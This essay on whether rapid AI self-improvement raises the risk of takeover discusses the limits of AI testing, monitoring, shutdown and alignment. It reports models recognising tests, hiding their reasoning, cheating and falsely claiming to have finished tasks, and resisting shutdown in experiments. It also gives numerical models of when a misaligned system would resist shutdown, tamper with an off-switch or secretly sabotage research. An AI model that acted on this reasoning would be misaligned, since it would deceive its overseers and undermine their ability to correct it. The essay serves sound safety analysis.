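Developers decide how far to trust a system partly from tests of that system and its predecessors. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, gives two reasons why good results may not predict later behaviour. The "lab mice problem" is that today's systems may be too limited to show the behaviour that would make later ones dangerous, just as experiments on mice can miss effects that matter in humans. The "King Lear problem" is that a system may behave well while people are in control and differently once it could take over. Lear learned what two of his daughters were like only after giving them his kingdom, and nobody can safely run the equivalent test on an AI system.

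Neither problem needs rapid progress, but rapid progress makes test results go out of date sooner. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The team will look at whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have already attempted it in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. If capability doubles every 16 weeks, OpenAI's models will be about twice as capable at the end of the assessment as at the start. If it doubled every two weeks, they would be about 400 times as capable. The findings could be correct about the models the team examined and still be poor evidence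 about the ones in use when the assessment ends.

A company can rerun automated tests on each new model within hours, but this solves the problem only if the old tests still measure the right thing. Developers reported in 2025 that some models could recognise tests. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) says that safety testers of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, found that it could recognise tests about half the time. This makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It doesn't show that Astra was hiding anything, because a model that recognises a test may behave the same way outside it.

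Developers also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. Rodriguez reports that Astra wrote much less of this reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects such monitoring to become less effective as models do more of their computing without showing it, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Pachocki's essay gives two more reasons: the chain of thought is getting more complex, and models are getting better at manipulating it.

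All of these are effects of capability, so slow progress would eventually produce them too. Rapid self-improvement would leave researchers less time to find a substitute for readable reasoning before they needed one. It could also make reasoning less readable. If AI systems do most of the research, they may find a better way to build models, perhaps one in which the models hardly reason in words, and the company may adopt it between rounds of tests.

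### Fewer warning signs

Warning signs would come from systems capable enough to cause a serious incident but not a catastrophe. If progress is discontinuous, AI may skip this range of capability. If progress is smooth but very fast, such systems will exist only briefly.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the range spans four doublings of capability, and systems within it cause a serious incident once every 20 weeks on average, at random times. If each doubling takes 16 weeks, development takes 64 weeks to cross the range and the chance of at least one incident is 96%, compared with eight weeks and 33% if each doubling takes two weeks. The company might also keep the intermediate systems in-house, so that nobody outside would see what went wrong.

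This result assumes that the number of incidents depends on how much time passes. It may depend more on how much work AI systems do, and during rapid self-improvement a great many copies would be working. If the systems did eight times as much work each week, and incidents rose in proportion, the chance of at least one incident would again be 96%. The remaining problem would be the lack of time to learn from it.

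The cybersecurity entrepreneur Zack Korman expects plenty of warnings. In a debate with Shapira, *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, he argues that bad things can happen without causing extinction, and that people then get a chance to stop them. The warning could come from another company. Shapira replies that he expects major qualitative shifts in what AI can do. Korman would be persuaded only if someone showed that such a shift can do harm that people cannot reverse.

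Recent events give Korman some support, because AI systems have already caused serious incidents without causing a catastrophe. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, also treats one of these incidents as a warning. He argues that the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. But he also reports that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Incidents could therefore become rarer either because training had solved the problem or because it had taught the models to hide it, and developers would need time to find out which.

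### AI systems as monitors

If AI systems do years of research in a few months, people cannot read most of it. The company can either slow the research to the speed of human review or have AI systems do the reviewing too. Slowing the research might prevent rapid self-improvement (R), because human review would hold up the other tasks, which is one of the four frictions that Chan and colleagues list. If R is true, the company has therefore probably given the reviewing to AI systems. This connects R to weak human oversight even if speed does not cause the weakness, because weak oversight may have helped make the speed possible.

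OpenAI already relies on AI for much of its monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which probes first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use. Investigative agents can go through the full record and decide whether human responders, the last stage, need to step in.

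AI monitors may have the same faults as the systems they watch. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that current models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. They do this mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. This is one person's experience, not a controlled study, but a monitor with the same faults would claim to have checked everything when it hadn't, and would be least reliable on the hardest cases.

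Suppose a sound monitor misses 5% of dangerous problems, while one with the same fault as the system it watches misses 90%. If one monitor in ten has the fault, the average miss rate is 13.5%. But developers need to know the miss rate for systems that have the fault. If the monitor and the system came out of the same training, a faulty system is more likely to have a faulty monitor. If 60% of faulty systems have one, monitors miss 56% of the problems in those systems. A developer who tested its monitors only on sound systems with planted problems would see a miss rate of 13.5% and be far too confident in them.

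A shared fault of this kind would also be a common cause of M and F1, whether or not R is true.

In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that AI is valuable for alignment research but that people may be unable to trust its work. Anthropic does not expect its Claude models to be able to safely build their successors without meaningful human supervision or understanding. Amodei adds that AI systems that build the next generation too autonomously may improve faster than people can control, and that the process may need limits.

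### Can AI monitors keep up?

A company that can build a more capable AI researcher can also build a more capable AI monitor, which can work at the same speed as the systems it watches. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has set out a similar view, hopeful but conditional. In March 2026 he wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that models become better aligned as they become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Later that year he argued that people should keep control of AI, and that AI monitoring could let them do so. In Mowshowitz's summary of that post, aligned AI systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use their lead to keep the misaligned systems too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks this will fail on the current path, and that success would require a cap on the rate of progress.

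The games give some support to the hopeful part of Barak's argument. In three of the four, Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did, so if both sides improved together, monitoring would become more likely to succeed. The low success rates came from monitors that were much less capable than the systems they monitored, so Barak's argument depends on keeping that gap small.

The capability gap between a trusted monitor and the system it watches depends on how long developers take to vet a model before they trust it as a monitor. If vetting takes eight weeks, the newest trusted monitor is always eight weeks behind the newest system. That is a 1.4-fold gap if capability doubles every 16 weeks, and a 16-fold gap if it doubles every two weeks. If monitors can cope with at most a twofold gap, they can't keep up once capability doubles faster than every eight weeks.

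Faster vetting could also meet this condition. If AI systems could cut vetting to a day, two-week doublings would leave a gap of only about 5%, and if vetting sped up as fast as everything else, no cap would be necessary. But some parts of vetting may be hard to speed up. Rare behaviour may appear only over weeks of real use, and people need time to understand what they are approving. If there is a minimum vetting time and the doublings keep getting shorter, the gap will eventually become too wide, unless one of the frictions on AI progress stops the acceleration first. Handing more of the vetting to AI systems also means trusting them before anyone has vetted them. A company could avoid the lag by having a new model monitor its own copies, but those monitors would be the most likely to share its faults.

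Barak's claim that his plan needs a cap is therefore not strictly true, but it is probably right if acceleration continues for long. According to Mowshowitz, Barak does not know a good way to set a cap, and another supporter of a speed limit, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, admits to having no idea how to measure it. OpenAI has proposed an approach that would not require anyone to choose a speed. In an essay of 30 November 2026, which Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises, the company says that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. It says the test for the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Progress would then wait for vetting, however long that took. But someone would have to judge whether a model can still be monitored, possibly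 from tests that the model recognises.

A cap might also slow progress so much that R became false. Barak's argument would then describe a way to avoid R, so it would give no reason to lower the probability of F1 given R. Not every cap would slow progress that much. The policy writer Dean Ball, who signed an open letter on pacing AI development, wants a temporary slowdown to a rate that is still much faster than today's. Progress at that rate could still count as rapid self-improvement, and if vetting kept up, developers would have a much better chance of noticing a problem in time.

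## Why would rapid self-improvement make shutdown more likely to fail?

A developer who discovers a misaligned system in time still has to stop it. F2 is the assumption that the developer fails to stop it. This could happen because the developer is unwilling to, because the people who need to act are too slow, or because the system prevents them from acting. The first two can happen without any resistance from the system.

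### Developers who do not want to stop

A developer that stops a valuable system loses money and perhaps its lead. Christiano says that AI companies push on even when they recognise problems because they assume someone else will build the technology if they don't. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano fears a "race to the bottom". These pressures exist at any speed of progress, but rapid self-improvement means that a pause leaves a company further behind. If a company pauses for 12 weeks while an equally advanced rival carries on, the rival ends up 1.7 times as capable if its capability doubles every 16 weeks, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every two weeks.

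The leading company would give up much less by pausing if it alone had rapid self-improvement. Suppose it is ten doublings ahead of a rival whose systems still double every 16 weeks. The rival would need about three years to catch up through its own research, so the leader could pause for a long time without losing its lead. In that case R would make F2 less likely.

Theft could remove this advantage. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano says that slowing down during an intelligence explosion would be "very costly and painful", partly because AI companies' security is too weak. If a company held back a powerful system for safety reasons, he thinks there is a good chance that the system, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen. During rapid self-improvement, the thieves would also get the AI researchers that produced the company's lead. The company would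 then have a close rival again, and stopping would be as hard as before. According to Gibbs, Christiano especially worries that the United States might decide further development is unsafe only after an adversary has obtained important AI technology.

Mowshowitz agrees about theft but thinks people worry far too much that rivals would catch up by themselves during a pause. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), he writes that a model running on commercial cloud services around the world seems impossible to protect from a hostile state. A model used only inside its developer has at least some chance. The most advanced systems in a period of rapid self-improvement might well be internal, so theft is a serious possibility but not a certainty. Better security beforehand would make it less likely.

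Developers may also disagree about whether a model needs to be shut down. Test results can be ambiguous, because a model may behave badly after misunderstanding the instructions or behave well because it recognised the test. More research could resolve the disagreement, but R leaves less time for research and makes each week of delay more damaging.

Hanson's argument that companies have good reason to be careful because they bear most of the losses from their mistakes is less convincing for a takeover than for ordinary faults. Everyone would bear the losses from a takeover, but a company that stopped because of a false alarm would bear most of the cost itself. A company that considered only its own losses would therefore want stronger evidence of danger before stopping than the public would, and it would want even stronger evidence if pausing became more expensive.

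### Institutions that act too slowly

Even a company that is willing to act may not be able to solve the problem by itself. If other developers have similar systems, or if copies are running on computers that the company doesn't own, it needs help from rivals, cloud providers and governments. If capability doubles every two weeks, an eight-week investigation can be too slow, and governments usually take longer than eight weeks to agree on drastic action.

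Christiano's case for slowing down immediately rests on this difference in speed. According to Gibbs, he described AI going from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in just a few months. People would need a way to slow development before those months began, because they could not create one in time afterwards. He thinks the "brakes" may already be inadequate. He wants developers to stop training bigger and smarter models until better brakes exist, but he is not asking anyone to give up AI.

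Institutions can do some of the slow work in advance. A government could decide beforehand who has the authority to order a shutdown and what evidence would justify one, and companies could practise carrying it out. AI companies paused some of their own work in 2026, so they can act when they choose to. With such plans in place, R would add much less to the probability of F2. But someone would still have to judge whether the evidence was strong enough, and an official who expected the decision to cost billions might hesitate even with a clear plan.

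Slow progress makes shutdown difficult for a different reason. In the gradual takeover scenarios, hospitals, banks and power companies come to depend on AI systems over years, so switching the systems off would do serious harm. If AI systems inside one company improved themselves rapidly over a few months, the rest of the economy would have little time to become dependent on the newest ones. A shutdown would then do less harm to institutions, though they would have less time to decide on it.

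### Systems that prevent their own shutdown

In the second of his three Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano argued that AI systems might soon be able to overpower human institutions if they tried, and that shutting them down would be harder than it sounds. Christiano and Wiblin list the advantages he expects the systems to have: hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons.

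A shutdown could fail for political reasons even without exotic technology. A large shutdown requires officials to order it, companies to carry it out and the public to tolerate the disruption. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano expects this cooperation to be hard to get. Those who gave up AI would face risks of their own while other people, companies and countries kept using it.

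An AI system could make cooperation even harder. Christiano said it could recruit human allies or play people with conflicting goals off against one another. If a government took dramatic steps to regain control, ordinary people might be unable to tell whether AI had caused the emergency or whether the government or a technology company was abusing AI. Each explanation would be plausible, so the confusion would be hard to clear up. A government that wanted to seize an AI company for bad reasons could also claim to be preventing a takeover.

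A few weeks of argument might give a system that used these methods enough time, so it would not need a loyal following. But it would need a way to reach people outside the company. If the developers had cut off its outside access, it could try to persuade only the staff, so the case is stronger for systems already in wide use. Rapid self-improvement would help a system become good at persuasion and hacking sooner, and would leave governments less time to learn what a real AI emergency looks like. It would help less with weapons and robots, at least at first, because someone has to build and test them, and rapid self-improvement speeds up research much more than construction.

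Better shutdown technology could make it harder for an AI system to resist being turned off. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that nobody can simply pull the plug on a clever AI system. He thinks a working off-switch would require a cryptographic shutdown code that a dangerous model could not crack, disable or delete when it copied itself. For models that anyone can download, he sees no solution except a permanent safety lock that manufacturers build into the chips. Replacing the world's AI chips would take years, so these locks would have to be widespread before rapid self-improvement began.

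### When would a system choose to resist?

Ability to resist isn't enough, because a system also needs a reason to try. In 2024 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out a framework for working out when an AI system would rationally try to take over the world, and he noted that it also applies to lesser forms of power-seeking, such as interfering with shutdown. The framework has three groups of conditions:

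- The system must be an agent of the right kind. It makes plans and carries them out reliably, and its search for plans is broad enough to include takeover.
- It must have goals of the right kind. It cares about causing some outcome in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and be of use.
- Its incentives must favour the attempt.

Carlsmith thinks companies will tend to create most of the first two groups on purpose, because people want AI systems that can plan and get results over long periods. He is less sure that the systems' goals will extend far enough into the future. The incentives depend on how much the system would gain from success, how satisfied it would be with its best alternative, how strongly it objects to the methods it would have to use, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be for it.

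In this example of how these interact, the system values success at 100, failure at 0 and its best peaceful alternative at 85. The plan involves lying to people, and the system's aversion to lying lowers the value of any attempt by 10. The table below shows the results. Its last column is for a system with so many possible plans that it can find one it barely objects to, which lowers the value by only 1.

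| Chance of success | Value of the attempt, few routes | Value of the attempt, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 19 |
| 50% | 40 | 49 |
| 80% | 70 | 79 |
| 99% | 89 | 98 |

The system's goals are the same in every row, but it attempts a takeover only in the last, because in the others the peaceful alternative is better. In the bottom right-hand cell, even a system 97% satisfied with peaceful cooperation would attempt a takeover. The choice is simple for a system that can win easily and by many routes, because it faces little of the risk that a weaker system has to weigh. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on the assumption of an easy win. Without that assumption, he says, fairly imprecise training against lying or harming people might be enough to deter a system.

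The calculation is different for shutdown, because a system that obeyed the order would lose its peaceful alternative, and one that resisted and failed might be no worse off than if it had obeyed. Suppose continued operation is worth 85 to the system and shutdown is worth 20, whether it obeys or resists and fails. With the same aversion of 10, it would resist if its chance of success were above about 15%. A misaligned system might therefore resist shutdown long before it would attempt a takeover. Failed resistance could still leave it worse off than obeying, for example if the developers responded by retraining other copies that shared its goals.

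Capability affects both whether a system resists shutdown and whether it succeeds, which is another dependence that multiplying average probabilities can miss. Suppose half of all misaligned systems are weak, and these resist 10% of the time and succeed in 10% of their attempts. The other half are strong, and they resist 90% of the time and succeed in 90% of their attempts. A forecaster who used the averages, a 50% chance of resisting and a 50% chance of being able to succeed, would multiply them and get 25%. The correct probability that a system resists and succeeds is 41%, because the systems that resist are mostly the ones that can succeed.

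Rapid self-improvement would shorten the period in which systems are too weak to expect to succeed at resisting shutdown. Carlsmith hopes that people could use these weaker systems to improve alignment research, cybersecurity and coordination before stronger ones arrive. Rapid self-improvement would let people do more research each week but leave them fewer weeks to use the results. It could also affect whether a system resists now or waits. If the system expected a successor with different goals to replace it within weeks, it would gain little by waiting and might resist even if its chances were poor. If it expected the successor to share its goals, it would have good reason to wait.

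### Has anyone shown that shutdown would be difficult?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the usual arguments, both informal and formal, fall well short of showing that it is difficult to design an AI system that shuts down when asked. His paper *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) considers only situations in which the system's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. The system must shut down on request in those situations, not try to prevent the request, and otherwise be good at pursuing its goals.

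One informal argument uses Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis to conclude that systems with many different goals would likely avoid shutdown, because they would have a reason to stay in operation. Thorstad finds two gaps in this argument. First, a system may have several final goals, and what serves one may conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. Whether the system would resist shutdown depends on all its goals and how much weight it gives to each. Second, the argument has to show that the system would avoid shutdown even when continuing to operate would cause a catastrophe, which would itself prevent the system from achieving many possible goals. To close these gaps, a defender would have to assume that the system puts no value on human welfare, or that its other goals often outweigh a catastrophe.

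The other informal argument rests on experiments in which leading AI models avoided shutdown, sometimes even after researchers told them to allow it. Thorstad accepts that these results support a prediction that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations. But he does not accept that they tell us much about catastrophes, because the models were doing harmless tasks, often had no reason to think that anything but the task mattered, and mostly complied once the instructions and the reasons for them were clear. He takes some of these experiments to show that developers need to give clear orders, but they can also be read as showing that a tendency to resist can arise without anyone intending it and can be hard to remove from some models.

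The most precise argument he considers is a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. It concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make it more or less likely that someone presses it. Five of Thornley's six assumptions are fairly standard principles of rational choice. The sixth is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thornley proves that, under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one.

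A numerical example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the agent values staying on at 10 and being shut down at 4, and there is a 50% chance that someone presses the shutdown button if the agent leaves it alone. Leaving the button alone is then worth an average of 7. If tampering cuts the chance of a press to 10%, it is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, so the agent tampers. The result can change without the sixth assumption. If the agent dislikes tampering enough to take 3 off its value, tampering is worth 6.4 and the agent leaves the button alone.

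Thorstad uses his dog to illustrate a way around this problem. The dog wants to eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when he asks. Its unconditional preference is to eat the thing, but that doesn't determine what it will do once he asks it not to. An AI system might similarly prefer to stay on but prefer to shut down if asked. Such a preference would meet the first of his three requirements more easily than the second. Just as a dog that always obeys may learn to stay out of earshot, a system that would obey a shutdown request may still have a reason to prevent anyone from sending one.

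The point about mixed goals still holds if R is true, because rapid self-improvement does not directly imply anything about what a system values. But the full scenario also assumes the strong form of M, in which humans are in the way of the system's goals. Anyone who grants that has already granted much of what Thorstad finds missing, so his objection is more a reason to doubt the strong form of M than to doubt F2 given M. A system might also resist shutdown because it did not believe that its actions would end in catastrophe.

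His criticism of the experiments also still holds, though R makes both reassuring and alarming experiments less informative, since both describe models that would soon be out of date. His answer to the theorem becomes weaker as capability grows. Suppose an agent's aversion to tampering lowers the value of tampering by only 1. An agent that could cut the chance of the button being pressed from 50% to 40% would gain 0.6 before subtracting that 1, so it would leave the button alone. One that could cut the chance to 10% would gain 2.4, so it would tamper. An aversion that restrains today's systems might therefore fail to restrain their successors, unless it is absolute or grows stronger with capability.

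Thorstad also argues that the technical solutions researchers have proposed impose a high "safety tax", meaning that systems designed to accept shutdown perform worse at their other tasks. He thinks a better understanding of when systems resist shutdown would help people decide whether to accept this loss of performance. Under R the tax could be higher, because a small loss would slow the research that improves the next system, and the loss would compound. A developer in a close race would then be less willing to accept it. Thorstad's arguments don't address unwilling developers or slow institutions, so those two obstacles would remain even if he is right about everything else.

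### Chances to intervene

Korman thinks people would stop a dangerous system even if its developer couldn't. He runs a company that uses AI to monitor AI agents, and he expects security failures to give people many chances to learn, fight back and, if necessary, halt the development of superintelligence. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* similarly describes any path to extinction as having checkpoints that would warn people of the danger.

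In their debate, Shapira said he could see nobody with the power to stop all the AI companies. Korman replied that someone other than the developer could step in. For example, he said, the president could order drone strikes if OpenAI had lost control of its systems. He also said that humanity would easily defeat a data centre full of Einsteins. Shapira answered that a billion such minds, thinking ten times as fast as people, could take over the world.

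Korman's point about outside force largely holds even if AI improves itself rapidly. A strike on a known building takes hours however fast AI is improving. Rapid self-improvement also needs a great deal of computing power, so the systems would probably be in a few large data centres whose locations governments know. Copies that escaped to scattered computers might keep working, but they would have trouble improving as fast. A government willing to act early could therefore stop the rapid improvement even if it could not find every copy.

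But someone must first decide to order a strike, and delay and confusion would do the most damage at that stage. A president would need to be sure that the danger was real and that attacking one of the country's most valuable companies was the best response, while some advisers warned that rivals abroad would carry on developing AI. Rapid self-improvement leaves less time for that decision. If progress is smooth, earlier and less serious failures might prepare people to make the decision, as Korman expects. Attempts by weak systems to resist shutdown would help, because most would fail and some would be visible.

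Korman also says that many past dangers could have ended badly and didn't. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be alive to record human extinction. In most past dangers, people were also as able to respond after the first failure as before it. Under R, the systems could be much more capable by the time a government decided what to do. A strike that would have worked in the first week might fail in the sixth if copies had spread to other countries by then.

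## Does rapid self-improvement make misaligned goals more likely, or less?

Failures of monitoring and shutdown lead to a takeover only if a system is misaligned. The forecaster in the first worked example thought that rapid self-improvement (R) made misaligned goals (M) twice as likely, but her figures were only an illustration. Writers disagree about whether R makes M more or less likely.

### Training that stops working

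Developers train an AI system at one level of capability and hope the effects of that training will last when the system, or a successor built on the same methods, becomes more capable. In a 2022 post, Soares argued that they won't. He expects a system will at some point be able to master fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, and that its good behaviour will not carry over to them. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

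His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection gave apes hunger and sexual desire because apes with these desires left more descendants. Humans inherited the desires. When they became able to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without having children.

Soares thinks that capability spreads to new fields more easily than alignment because accurate reasoning helps with almost every task, so many kinds of training push a system towards it. Nothing pushes as strongly towards the goals its developers chose, because a system can reason equally well in pursuit of other goals. Better reasoning may also show the system that habits such as accepting shutdown interfere with its goals. He imagines a company that trains its systems to leave a game when certain characters tell them to. The results are excellent at first,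 but the habit disappears after the systems' capability spreads to new fields.

This prediction rests on an analogy, and a common reply is that natural selection had no foresight, whereas developers can anticipate a problem and change the training. The prediction is also hard to test. Soares admits that most of the advance evidence he expects has already appeared, so people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late.

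He also says that recursive self-improvement is only one way to reach the turn. Humans, for example, overtook the other animals without redesigning their own brains. If he is right, M would be likely in any sufficiently capable system, however slowly people built it. R would still matter because it would bring such systems sooner and leave developers fewer chances to correct the training along the way.

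*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capability. It traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how autonomously AI systems act and how much people supervise them. One commenter on the review was optimistic because developers learn from each generation of models and can fix gaps in its training before they build the next. But the commenter warned that this reasoning might fail if AI systems began to improve themselves, especially without human involvement. Someone can therefore reject Soares's prediction for ordinary progress and still think that rapid self-improvement makes misaligned goals more likely.

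### Errors passed from one generation to the next

If AI systems do most of the research during rapid self-improvement, they will probably do most of the alignment research too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan for doing this. People first establish that one AI agent is not scheming, meaning that it is not secretly pursuing its own objective. That agent helps to align a second and provides the evidence that the second is safe, the second does the same for a third, and so on. Like nested oversight, the plan relies on small steps from each system to the next.

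Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that the plan could fail even if no agent sabotages it. Alignment research includes many questions on which human judgement is unreliable, such as how much an honesty test reveals about a system's behaviour when the stakes are real. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. And because the agents share training data and methods, they may share blind spots, so ten studies that agree could provide little more evidence than one. Later work exposes such errors in most fields, but in alignment, an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

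An error could also grow. An agent that slightly prefers results that look good to results that are right would choose training methods for its successor partly by how good the results look, so the successor may have a stronger version of the same fault. If each generation made the fault 30% worse, it would be about 14 times as bad after ten generations. But if each generation removed 30% of the fault it inherited, less than 3% would remain. A long chain of generations is therefore dangerous only if faults grow faster than checks remove them.

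Rapid self-improvement would produce ten generations of AI systems in the time developers might otherwise take to build one or two. People would have less time to find out whether a fault was growing. Repairs would also take more work, because developers who found a fault in one system would have to check every successor it had helped train.

Current models have faults that could be passed on in this way. Bowkis and colleagues cite results in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Rapid self-improvement would probably depend on large teams of agents, which may be worse. A study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. These results make it plausible that the first model in the chain would have faults,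 but they don't measure whether faults grow from one generation to the next.

### Would a misaligned AI build its successor?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib uses the standard case for AI risk to argue against the assumption of rapid self-improvement. He argues that a more capable AI system threatens the less capable system that built it for the same reasons that it threatens people, so most systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. Words such as "want" and "fear" are shorthand here for how a goal-directed system would act.

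An AI system that makes paper clips might be able to build a better system but struggle to pass on its own goal. If it gave the successor a copy of its training objective, and that objective rewarded a system only for the clips it made itself, the two would be rivals. They could instead share one objective, so that a clip made by either counted for both, but the successor might still learn a different goal from it. For example, training may have taught the first system to value bending wire, because bending earned the reward, while the successor might discover that casting clips in moulds is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would make more clips, but without the bending that the first system cared about. The first system couldn't simply copy its learned goal into the successor either, because that goal is spread over billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret.

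Trial and error would not solve this problem. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib points out that a successor whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones, so it would not turn itself back into the original.

Whether a system would hold back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved system. The table gives Salib's assessment of all six orders. The third column gives his first estimate of the danger to people, and the last gives his estimate for a world where that order was likely.

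| Order of abilities | What the system does | Danger at first sight | Danger if this order were likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves, then pauses | Moderate | Moderate or high |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves to the limit | High | Low |
| See risk, improve, align | Pauses from the start | Low | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Pauses from the start | Low | Low |
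| Align, see risk, improve | Improves to the limit | High | Low |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves to the limit | High | Low |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because most people can understand the risk, only a few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if AI systems have any influence over it. The danger falls in three of the rows because those orders would be likely only if alignment were easier than it seems. For example, if alignment were easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon.

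If Salib is right, harder alignment makes M more likely and R less likely. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, M has a probability of 80% and R 10%. If it is easy, M has a probability of 20% and R 30%. The overall probability of M is then 50%, but someone who learned that R was true should lower it to 35%, because rapid self-improvement would be evidence that alignment was easy, not because it would have improved any system's goals.

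This argument is only partly reassuring, because a misaligned system might solve alignment for its own purposes during the pause. It could then build far more capable successors that shared its goals, and rapid self-improvement and misaligned goals would occur together. Salib describes the pause as a race to solve alignment in which people would have "a fighting chance".

### When people drive the improvement

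A company can decide to build the next model whether or not the current one would gain from it. Salib accepts that people could waste the pause by pushing AI past human ability themselves, or by letting millions of human-level copies work together. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that companies already use their models to help develop the next ones. In the numerical example, if companies pressed on so that R had a 20% probability whether alignment was hard or easy, learning that R was true would leave the probability of M at 50%.

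A model could refuse to help, but its developers would probably treat the refusal as a fault and train it away. Salib suggests that AI systems might instead secretly slow human research by corrupting data, planting bugs or producing useless results. That could keep R false, but only because misaligned systems were deceiving their developers.

The argument also fails for a system whose goals are short-term. A system that cares only about finishing today's task loses nothing if its successor cares about something else next month. It would also lack the lasting goals that the dangerous form of M requires. But its successors might acquire such goals, perhaps because developers trained them on longer projects, and the first system would have had no reason to prevent this. Salib himself excludes narrow AI tools that are unaware of their own goals. He says people might use such tools to improve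 AI, and calls this a serious danger.

A system could also improve itself with little risk to its goals by running on faster chips or making exact copies of itself. Salib replies that copies might compete with one another if each cared only about its own output, but this does not apply to a system that cares about the total number of paper clips, whoever makes them. Salib also argues that a system would need something like a chip factory to speed itself up, which people might notice. This objection has little force if a company is supplying the chips.

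Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect self-interest to prevent self-improvement for long, although Sable, the AI in their book, delays improving itself. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to the book, says that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, but not necessarily in ways that people would like. Salib's argument gives a system a reason to wait until it can align its successor. Even that delay depends mostly on companies while they control the research.

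### Does more intelligence bring better goals?

A system intelligent enough to redesign itself might also be intelligent enough to see that its goals are bad. If so, R would make the dangerous form of M less likely. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, give philosophical grounds for taking this possibility seriously. They reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk from AI as follows:

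1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

The second premise is Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis". Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. The first needs general intelligence, the whole range of human cognitive abilities, including reflecting on goals and thinking about ethics. The second needs instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid. If it keeps one meaning, they say, at least one premise is false. They still think that instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

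Müller and Cannon give one example of a superintelligent system whose goal is to win at the board game Go. Defenders of the standard argument readily suppose that the system could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would stop there and never consider that killing everyone is bad.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he accepts that a superintelligent system could think about ethics at least as well as people can. But he argues that it would judge any other goal by the one it already has. A system whose goal is to maximize the number of paper clips would compare goals by how many paper clips each would lead to, and would nearly always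 keep its own. It might give up that goal if, for example, a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paper clip unless it did. The Go player could likewise understand that killing people breaks the Ten Commandments without giving that any weight.

Häggström concedes that this reply is partly circular. It assumes that a superintelligent system can have a stable goal such as making paper clips, which is part of what he is trying to defend. The assumption would be false if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and any agent that knew them had to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it holds but does not rule it out.

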